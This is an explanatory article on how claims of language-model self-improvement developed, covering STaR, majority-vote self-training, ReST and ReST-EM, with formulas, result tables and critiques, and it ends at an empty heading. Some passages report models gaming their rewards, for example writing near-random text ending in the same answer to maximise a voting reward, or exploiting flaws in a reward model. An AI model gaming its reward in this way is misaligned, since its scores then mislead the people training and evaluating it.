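# From STaR to ReST-EM: how claims that language models can improve themselves developed, 2022 to 2023

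## How did STaR teach a language model from its own reasoning?

Bootstrapping a language model means training it on its own outputs after a filter has removed the bad ones. Each pass of sampling, filtering and training is a round. Between March 2022 and December 2023, four papers reported that a language model could improve itself this way. The first was *STaR* (2022), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and Google Research. "Large Language Models Can Self-Improve", ReST and ReST-EM followed. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, has the model reason through questions with known answers, trains it only on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeats the process.

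### Background

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters on an enormous body of text to make each token as probable as possible given the tokens before it. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, call this the foundational principle of the current era of language models. Pretraining produces a base model, which isn't specialized for any particular task. Fine-tuning specializes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few-shot prompt doesn't change the parameters. Instead, the user puts a few solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern.

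By early 2022 several groups had found that models do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) called these steps a chain of thought; they are also commonly called a rationale. To get a model to write them, one only has to add reasoning to each example in the prompt, so that a pair (question, answer) becomes a triple (question, reasoning, answer), as the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Xiang and colleagues favour the explanation that writing out a chain lets the network do more computation on a problem before it produces the answer.

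However, Zelikman and colleagues noted that few-shot models prompted with rationales generally performed well below models fine-tuned on a large set of answers without rationales. The obvious remedy was to fine-tune on a large set of rationales, but these were hard to obtain. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, had paid crowdworkers to explain the right answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They collected explanations for 7,610 training questions in the test's first version and 9,741 in its second. Their web form rejected explanations under four words, and they removed those that merely declared the answer the only correct option. Many of the remaining explanations were still noisy. Zelikman and colleagues found the sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" more than 400 times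 in the later version of the collection. Templates can produce rationales automatically, but only for problems where somebody already has a general solution or a decent rule of thumb.

### Self-training and expert iteration

Models that label their own training data long predate language models of this kind. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count self-training among the earliest methods for learning from mostly unlabelled data. A classifier learns from a small labelled set, labels the new examples it is most confident about, adds them to the set and learns again. In 1995, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* used this kind of procedure, already called bootstrapping, to tell apart the senses of a word. For "plant", it started with two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", which were enough to label 188 of 7,538 occurrences,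 and the classifier extended the labels from there. Yarowsky reported accuracy above 96%.

The method's main weakness is its filter. If examples are selected for training by the classifier's own confidence, its confident mistakes enter the training set and lead to more mistakes. Amini and colleagues list this snowball effect among the method's known problems.

Expert iteration gets better training data from search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, paired an "apprentice", a neural network that picks a move without searching, with an "expert", a tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before it moves. The search finds better moves than the network does alone. The network trains to imitate those moves, then guides the next search towards promising ones, which makes the expert stronger too. In Hex, a board game about connecting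 opposite edges, a search guided by a trained apprentice beat the plain search in 97% of games, while a plain search run for twice as long beat the original in only 56%. AlphaZero uses the same scheme. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to match the move probabilities that its own tree search returned. Starting from random play and the rules, it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

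Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration, but STaR does not use search. Its closest equivalent to an expert is the answer key, which stays the same in every round.

### The loop

People supply a base model, a large set of questions with an answer key, and a few worked examples that include rationales. For CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues took ten examples from Wei and colleagues and lightly corrected them. One example is the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", with the choices mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Its rationale is roughly that the answer should be the place where groceries go before the checkout, and of these choices a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding groceries, so the answer is (b).

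Suppose the grapes question were instead one of the thousands that the model has to solve. A round then goes as follows.

1. The model reads the worked examples and the question, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. If the answer is (b), the question, rationale and answer go into the training set. Any other answer sends the output to the bin.
3. After a failure the model tries again with a hint: the prompt now has the word "CORRECT" beside "grocery cart". If the new rationale arrives at (b), it joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had come up with it unaided. This step is rationalization.
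4. Fine-tuning starts afresh from the base model, on everything that the round has gathered.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy levels off.

The fresh start in step 4 is intended to prevent overfitting. It also means that only text passes from one round to the next, so a better model helps the next one only by writing more or better rationales for it to train on.

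STaR uses rationalization because the basic loop stalls without it. That loop trains only on questions that the model already answers correctly, so the model has nothing further to learn from once a round brings no new correct answers. Rationalization gives the model the answer and lets it work backwards to the reasoning, which gets some of the hard questions into the training set. The term comes from Rajani and colleagues, who had trained a model to explain an answer after choosing it and found that this helped less than explaining first.

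No one checks the reasoning at any point. Zelikman and colleagues assume that rationales which lead to right answers are, on the whole, better than those which lead to wrong ones. This allows false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and so pass the filter. In one example from their appendix, a squirrel has run up to its home, and the question is what the small dog is likely to be barking up. The model reaches the correct answer, a tree, by reasoning that squirrels are not small dogs.

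### What the filter optimises

The procedure sounds ad hoc, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a standard method of reinforcement learning. Write x_i for a question and y_i for its answer in the key. The model M samples a rationale r̂_i and an answer ŷ_i. The quantity to maximise is

J(M) = Σ_i E[ 1(ŷ_i = y_i) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ, and E is the average over what the model might sample. J is the expected number of correct answers; divide it by the number of questions and it becomes the expected share. To increase J, training needs its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, this comes out as

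∇J(M) = Σ_i E[ 1(ŷ_i = y_i) · ∇ log p_M(ŷ_i, r̂_i | x_i) ]

The expression is a policy gradient. Its second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled rationale and answer more probable, which is also the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on that text would move the parameters. The first factor is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so wrong answers contribute nothing. Discarding the failures and fine-tuning on the successes therefore follows this gradient without any reinforcement-learning machinery.

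STaR follows the policy gradient method from reinforcement learning only roughly. It uses the model's most likely output instead of random samples, which makes the gradient estimate steadier but biases the choice of rationales. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of data. Rationalization departs further from the method because it samples rationales from p(r | x, y), with the answer given, to improve the model's reasoning without the answer, p(r | x).

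The formula also explains the stall, because a question the model never gets right contributes zero to the sum, no matter how many others it has learned to solve.

### Results

The base model in every experiment was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Zelikman and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
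| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% | – |

The CommonsenseQA result drew the attention, because GPT-3 is about thirty times larger than GPT-J. I̶t̶ is a fair headline with two qualifications.

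GPT-3 had been trained on answers alone, so the comparison reflects differences in both size and method. The scores also come from the development set, on which the team ran STaR until it stopped improving and then reported the best result, which slightly inflates STaR's score. Human accuracy on the test is 89%.

Keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, as well as during sampling, mattered more than either. The figures in the table come from runs that did so. When the examples were left out during fine-tuning, STaR scored 60.9% without rationalization and 69.9% with it. The first score was less than a point above fine-tuning on bare answers, so nearly all of STaR's advantage over that baseline came from rationalization.

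On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the accuracy of answer-only fine-tuning but still failed on about nine problems in ten. The final training set covered 28.7% of the training questions, and rationalization supplied only 0.5%. Presumably GPT-J could seldom write a derivation that reached the correct answer, even when given that answer.

Addition showed the loop's effect most clearly. The model had to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out each column and carry in a "scratchpad", a format that predates chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Without rationalization, the model learned in stages, performing poorly on sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter.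 In a further run, Zelikman and colleagues introduced longer numbers during training, and the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had not been trained on sums of those lengths.

To test whether STaR improved the reasoning as well as the answers, the team asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one (p = .039), which is modest support from a small sample. They were also 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human explanation from the collection by Rajani and colleagues. Zelikman and colleagues do not take this as evidence of human-level reasoning, given the quality of that collection.

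On GSM8K, STaR ran for 36rounds without rationalization and another 10 with it. The first round normally had only 40 training steps and each later round had 20% more, so the tenth had about 200 and the thirtieth about 7,900. The team capped the growth at the thirtieth round to limit computation. Many of the 36 rounds therefore involved little training, so their number is little evidence of how often a model can benefit from a full pass over its own output.

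### Limits

Because STaR keeps only reasoning that reaches the correct answer, the first round needs a model that already beats chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. The filter also lets through bad reasoning when the model guesses correctly. A blind guess passes one time in five on a five-way question and half the time on a yes-or-no question, whatever reasoning precedes it. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning in such settings an open problem.

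The STaR team also tried to get more data by sampling at a higher temperature, the setting that makes outputs more varied. At 0.5 and 0.7, the models were consistently worse than with the plain loop because more of the right answers rested on wrong reasoning. The scratchpads also became meaningless. Rationalization carries a similar risk, and the ReST-EM team later rejected it because it produced too many false positives.

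STaR reduced the number of human-written rationales needed from thousands to ten, but it still needed a human-approved answer to every CommonsenseQA and GSM8K question it trained on. To avoid this requirement, Zelikman and colleagues suggested sampling many solutions and treating the most common final answer as correct, but they did not test the idea.

### Was STaR the first?

Zelikman and colleagues present STaR as, to their knowledge, the first technique that has a pretrained large language model iteratively use its language-modelling ability to improve itself. The claim does not hold if taken literally.

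A month earlier, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, had applied expert iteration to a 774-million-parameter language model pretrained on web text and mathematics. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. In each round it attempted some 25,000 theorems, the checker discarded the failed proofs, and the researchers fine-tuned the initial model afresh on the successful proofs and a library of human ones. Over eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems it proved on the first attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of the training data. On a separate set of generated inequalities, expert iteration eventually proved six from the hardest class, while repeated sampling without retraining proved none.

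Even earlier, in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) had retrained a pretrained model on its own verified proofs and proposed repeating the process as a strategy for "continuous self improvement". Two rounds of retraining on new proofs alone raised their smaller model's score from 34.8% to 38.2% and then 38.3%. Adding a value function, which estimates which goals are provable, raised it to 40.7%.

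Zelikman and colleagues distinguish STaR from Polu and colleagues' 2022 work, which they say required problems in Lean, a direct check of each proof, many sampled attempts, a separate value-function model, and a starting model already fine-tuned on mathematics. They are wrong about the separate model, since Polu and colleagues trained a single network both to write proof steps and to estimate the length of the remaining proof. The other requirements are accurate and limit where the method applies, but the earlier system was still a pretrained language model that improved by training on its own filtered output. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), which appeared two months after STaR, described the same proof loop as a "self-improvement cycle".

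STaR took the loop used to train theorem provers, in which a model generates solutions and trains on those that pass a check, and applied it to reasoning in ordinary language. It started from ten worked examples, whereas the provers had a library of human proofs. Because STaR checked only the final answer, it could be used on any question with a known answer, but it couldn't guarantee that the reasoning was sound. A proof that passes Lean's checker is correct at every step, while a STaR rationale can reach the right answer without justifying it, for example by choosing "tree" because squirrels are not dogs.

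## Can a model improve without an answer key?

Two of the four papers replaced STaR's answer key with another filter. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used a majority vote among the model's own solutions, which Zelikman and colleagues had suggested but not tested. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model, trained on human judgements to score outputs. Both methods produced real gains, but both filters can be wrong. If training continues long enough, the filter's score can keep rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse.

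### Majority vote as the filter

Huang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Google, tried training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on its own solutions, which they selected by voting. For each training question, they prompted PaLM with a few worked examples and sampled 32 solutions at a temperature of 0.7. They used the most common final answer as the label, whether or not it was right, and added every solution that reached it to the training set.

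One example in the paper is a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, then tips 20% of the total. Two of the three solutions shown add an $18 tip to $90 of food and get $108. The third leaves the appetizer out of both the tip and the total, which gives $96. Because $108 wins the vote, the two solutions that reach it become training data.

Each of these solutions appeared in the training set in four formats, to keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt. The formats varied in whether worked examples came before the question and whether the target was the full reasoning or only the answer. A question could therefore supply up to 128 training examples. Including the reasoning helped considerably. Training on the answer-only formats raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 61.6%, while training on all four raised it to 73.5%.

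### When does a vote help?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability p on each sample, and the samples are independent. With 31 samples, the vote is right if at least 16 of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σ_{k=16}^{31} C(31, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^{31−k}

The vote is right about 87% of the time if p is 60%, but only about 13% of the time if p is 40%. Voting makes a model that is usually right more accurate and one that is usually wrong less accurate. More samples widen the gap. With 301 samples, the vote is right more than 99.9% of the time in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second.

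Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If p differs from one half by γ, a vote of m samples differs from the model's underlying majority with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). Extra samples therefore reduce the noise in the vote but can't correct a wrong majority. Without outside information, the model generally can't be used to check whether its majority is right, because a confident error looks the same as a confident right answer.

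Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, since the right answer only has to be the most common one. An answer the model gives 30% of the time can still win the vote if the model's errors are spread over dozens of different numbers. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 56.5% with single answers and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples, and Huang and colleagues used this gap as their training signal.

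"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" reported that agreement was a good guide to accuracy. On GSM8K's training questions, the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of samples agreed on it. Every solution that reached the winning answer joined the training set, so a question with 30 such solutions counted three times as much as a question with 10. Wrong winning answers tended to have fewer solutions behind them, so they carried less weight.

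### What one round achieved

Huang and colleagues trained PaLM separately on the questions from each of six tests. DROP tests reading comprehension that involves numbers, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice science questions, and the two ANLI sets require judging whether one statement follows from another.

| Test | Single answer, before | Single answer, after | Voted answer, before | Voted answer, after |
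|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, the trained model's single answers were almost as accurate as the original model's votes. Much of the gain seems to come from the model giving at the first attempt the answer it used to reach by voting. That can't explain all of it, because on OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets the trained model's single answers beat the original model's votes. Voting still helped after training, although the comparison with the original model slightly favours the trained one, because the team sampled from it at a temperature of 1.2 after finding that this worked best on GSM8K and DROP. They believed the trained model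 needed a higher temperature because training had made its outputs less varied.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on all six sets of questions and tested it on six further tests to see whether the gains carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose on all six, with the largest gains on tests closely related to the training tasks, such as ANLI-A1 (68.8% to 79.2%). On the three tests they considered significantly different from the training tasks, the gains were 3.2 points (AQUA, algebra problems), 2.5 points (StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions) and 1.0 point (RTE, inference between sentences).

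The method still relied on people for the training questions and a few worked examples (eight for GSM8K). To reduce this reliance, the team gave PaLM ten real GSM8K questions, had it write new ones, and kept those on which its answers strongly agreed. Training on these raised single-answer accuracy to 66.2%, about 7 points below the result of training on the real questions.

UL2, a smaller public model, gained much less. Its single-answer accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.1% on GSM8K and fell by half a point on ANLI-A2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to size, arguing that larger models have more implicit reasoning to draw out. For GSM8K, inaccurate voting is a more direct explanation. UL2's votes were right on only 6.4% of the test questions, so if the training questions were similar, more than 90% of its training labels were wrong.

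All these figures come from a single round. Huang and colleagues did not report using the improved model to label a new training set, which would have made the process recursive. Some readers took the title to mean that it was. In the newsletter *Import AI 308* (2022), Clark used the headline "Recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)" and called the results "mindblowing". Another reader, in an online discussion that autumn, noticed that the paper did not mention multiple iterations and asked whether the figures were for one round or for the most that any number of rounds could achieve.

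### What happens if the voting continues?

In 2025, two groups ran the missing experiment using online reinforcement learning, which updates the model continually on fresh samples rather than in a few large rounds. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 64 solutions to each question and used the most common answer as the label. A solution received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't, and the labels changed as the model changed. The researchers trained the model on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

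Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On AMC, an easier competition, a smaller model's single answers became over 20 points more accurate than its original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues describe the accuracy of a model's original majority vote as the limit of earlier methods such as Huang's, although Huang's own results had already slightly exceeded that limit on three tests.

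Surprisingly, this worked on AIME even though the votes were right on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "Lucky Hit", where a wrong label still produces the correct reward. If the right answer is 7, the vote picks 4, and a sample's answer is 12, the sample correctly gets a reward of 0. The model's errors were so scattered that 92% of the rewards were correct at the start. This explains why wrong labels did less damage than one would expect, but the figure makes the method look a little better than it is. Most of those correct rewards were zeros, and on a problem with a wrong label, every sample that earned a 1 was wrong.

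Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model for longer and on larger sets of problems. At first, training on votes improved the model about as much as training on true answers. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, the vote-trained model's accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a voting reward, since the samples always agree.

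In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues, including several of the TTRL researchers, found the same rise and fall across five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. They tuned the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for drifting from a reference model. The model eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and under the most stable one it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

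Their theory shows why voting pushes in this direction. Let p be the probability that the model gives its commonest answer to a question, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to the voting reward has probability

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which amounts to multiplying the odds of the commonest answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would go to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates cover only part of that distance each time, but they move the same way. As long as the commonest answer stays the same, the model ends up giving it every time. A model that was right 40% of the time on a two-answer question ends up never being right.

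In TTRL, accuracy rose well above that of the original vote, which seems to conflict with the theorem. But the theorem assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answer to another. He et al. saw this in a small experiment with a related reward for confident outputs. They trained the model on single problems where the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set still went from wrong to right. Voting can therefore improve a model beyond its first votes, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

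The starting model makes a large difference. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and found that voting rewards helped only the model with extra pretraining on mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. A small Llama model could benefit from voting after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, but Rahman and colleagues had selected that reasoning for its correct final answers, so the fine-tuning relied on an answer key.

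Several measures delay or prevent the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy against true answers on 1% of the DAPO problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems also kept the model improving for longer. Taking all the votes from the original model and never updating them gave similar accuracy and much more stable training, since a model that repeats one answer no longer earns a reward for it. Huang and colleagues had fixed their labels in the same way, which also made their single round of training safer.

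Small test sets are fairly safe as well. On the 30 AIME problems, the model's samples soon gave the same answer to nearly every question, and once all the samples for a question earn the same reward, the model has nothing left to learn from them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead takes votes across reworded versions of a question, and its votes stayed accurate where the accuracy of plain voting declined sharply. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that even with such safeguards, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

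Voting also doesn't solve the problem of false positives. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, sampled solutions to GPQA questions from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model grade the reasoning. Even when many samples agreed on an answer and it was right, the reasoning was often faulty. Training on votes alone raised single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 84.2% to 85.7%, and adding the model's own estimate of whether its reasoning was correct raised it to 86.8%. This 8-billion-parameter model started above the level that PaLM had reached after training, so it had much less room to improve on this test.

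### ReST: filtering by a learned score

Voting requires final answers that can be counted, but two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word. Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore filtered translations with a reward model called Metric X, which scores a proposed translation of a given sentence. Their method, ReST, starts from a model trained on human translations and then alternates between two steps.

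Each round consists of one Grow step followed by several Improve steps. In the Grow step, the model writes many translations of each sentence in the training set. For IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English collection, it wrote 100 per sentence. These are added to the human translations, and the reward model scores the combined set. In each Improve step, the model trains only on translations that score above a threshold τ, which rises from one Improve step to the next through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

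Each Improve step minimises

J(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D_g} [ 1(R(x, y) > τ) · L(x, y; θ) ]

Here D_g is the enlarged dataset, x a sentence, y a translation, R its score and θ the model's parameters. L is the training loss. Gulcehre and colleagues tried several losses from reinforcement learning, but ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest rewards:

L(x, y; θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x)

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to each token y_t. The indicator 1(·) does the same job as in STaR's formula, with "scores above τ" in place of "matches the answer key".

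Raising the threshold gives the model better but fewer examples, which increases the risk of overfitting. ReST therefore continues training the previous model at a lower learning rate, whereas STaR restarts from the base model every round. Using the same samples for several Improve steps also saves computation, because sampling is the most compute-intensive part.

Gulcehre and colleagues obtained these average rewards on IWSLT 2014, on a scale from 0 to 100:

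| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on human translations | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 | 24 million |

The sample count listed for supervised training is odd because, according to the paper, that model trained only on the original human translations. Training on unfiltered samples added 1 point, and filtering the same samples added almost 6 more, so the filter accounts for most of the gain in the first round. The second Grow step added another 5.3 points but doubled the number of samples. On a separate English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

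Online reinforcement learning did poorly here, although it used 1.5 times as many samples as one Grow step. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues thought the drop might mean that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model.

### Higher rewards, but not better translations

The team then asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. Raters preferred every version of ReST to supervised training, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They rated one Grow step highest, while the rewards kept rising with a second, so at least some of that rise did not reflect anything the raters valued.

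Gulcehre and colleagues explain this as overfitting to the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, and each round moves the translations further from that data. Theirs had probably been trained mostly on good translations, and its scores varied widely on translations that people rated 3 or below. It also had some obvious defects, such as sometimes giving a higher score when a sentence was repeated, regardless of the translation's quality. Keeping only the highest-scoring translations favours those that the reward model overrates, and training then makes such translations more common.

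As a remedy, the ReST paper proposed having people rate some of the latest samples between Grow steps and fine-tuning the reward model on those ratings, but left this for future work. ReST already needed human translations to train the first model and human ratings to train the reward model, and the remedy would have required new ratings in every round.

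## Did ReST-EM show that models can go beyond human data?

ReST's reward model could overrate bad translations, so the next Google DeepMind team chose tasks where a computer can check each answer. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST and applied it to competition mathematics and programming. They called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, the statistical method they derived it from. Models trained on their own correct solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones. But people still supplied the problems and the means of checking the answers, so the title is accurate only about the solutions.

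### From expectation-maximization to a filter

Write p_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives solution y to problem x. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. Let O = 1 mean that the model has produced a good solution. Then

p(O = 1 | x) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · r(x, y)

which is simply the model's accuracy on x. Training should raise the logarithm of this quantity, but the sum runs over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it directly.

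Expectation-maximization raises a lower bound on it instead. It introduces a second distribution, q(y | x), which describes the solutions to train on. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and it follows that

log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[ log r(x, y) ] − KL[ q(y | x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ]

The first term on the right rules out any q that includes wrong solutions, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from what the model would write anyway, and is zero when the two match.

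The E-step holds the model fixed and picks the q that makes the bound as high as possible:

q(y | x) = p_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) / Σ_y′ p_θ(y′ | x) · r(x, y′)

The M-step holds q fixed and adjusts the model to maximise

Σ_y q(y | x) · log p_θ(y | x)

which is ordinary fine-tuning on solutions drawn from q.

Suppose a model answers a problem with one correct solution 30% of the time, another correct solution 10% of the time, and a wrong solution 60% of the time. The E-step gives these solutions weights of 75%, 25% and 0%. Sampling from the model and discarding the wrong solutions produces the same mixture, so in practice the E-step consists of keeping the correct solutions and the M-step consists of training on them.

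Neither the E-step nor the M-step can lower the bound, and after an E-step the bound equals the log-accuracy. The model's total log-accuracy on the training problems therefore can't fall from one round to the next. This guarantee applies only to the training problems and assumes exact steps, whereas ReST-EM estimates q from a few dozen samples.

All the samples in a round come from the model as it was at the start of that round. Singh and colleagues thought online reinforcement learning required too much computation for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

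### Settings

The team used 7,500 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, which come with test cases. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every MATH problem or 64 to every APPS problem, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt included a few worked examples.

ReST-EM kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem for training. Without a cap, a problem that the model solved in 30 of 32 attempts would supply 30 times as many examples as a problem it solved once. The cap also brings the training closer to the method's derivation, which gives every problem equal weight.

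Each round then fine-tuned the original PaLM 2 model, as in STaR, and stopped when the reward on a separate validation set no longer improved. Unlike ReST, ReST-EM adds no human-written outputs to the training set. It also doesn't need ReST's rising thresholds, since every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions.

### What PaLM 2 gained

On MATH, test accuracy rose for three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and test accuracy fell in the second. But accuracy on the training problems rose steadily every round. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to a small set of problems. That would also explain why the effect was stronger on APPS, which has about a third as many problems as MATH.

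If most of the gain comes in one round, a single larger round might do as well as several. The team tested this by taking three times the usual number of samples from the original PaLM 2-L, the largest model, and training once. These are the MATH results for that model:

| PaLM 2-L | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round with three times the samples, single answer | 40.3% |
| Two rounds, single answer | 41.0% |
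| Three rounds, single answer | 41.9% |
| No bootstrapping, vote over 64 samples | 44.02% |
| After ReST-EM, vote over 64 samples | 48.82% |

Three ordinary rounds use the same number of samples as the single large one, so the extra 1.6 points suggest that it helps to sample from an improved model. But the margin is small, since a score near 41% on a test of 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and differences between training runs add to that. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly lower accuracy than training on 2,000, which the team attributed to variation between runs. Repeating the runs would have cost too much.

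The voting results show how much the original model could already do. After three rounds of training, the model's single answers still scored about 2 points below what it had achieved by voting before training. The trained model also had a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, at every k tested, although its lead was usually largest at k = 1. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that ReST-EM might not close the gap between a model's single answers and its pass@k.

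Other groups have since obtained gains of similar size on open models. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that, compared with fine-tuning on human solutions, ReST-EM raised Mistral-7B's score on MATH from 17.0% to 22.8% and Llama-3-8B's score on APPS from 9.3% to 14.5%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 32 samples hardly changed, from 60.8% to 60.0% on MATH and from 43.5% to 43.9% on APPS.

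### Other tests and the fresh start

Training on MATH also improved accuracy on GSM8K, and this gain grew with further rounds. Training on APPS improved results on HumanEval, another programming test, but the second round reversed some of the gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 varied tasks, the team saw no major decline on any task, and the MATH-trained model did better than the original when both wrote out their reasoning. The team also graded the model by hand on the 2023 Hungarian high-school mathematics final, where it beat every model in the comparison except GPT-4.

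Starting from the base model each round seems to have protected these other abilities. When the team instead continued from the previous round's model, accuracy was similar on APPS but much lower on HumanEval.

*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) later found, in experiments on small open models, that continuing from the latest model instead of starting fresh raised STaR's average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. It measured accuracy only on the kind of task that the model had trained on, so a fresh start could still be better for other tasks.

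### Do larger models gain more?

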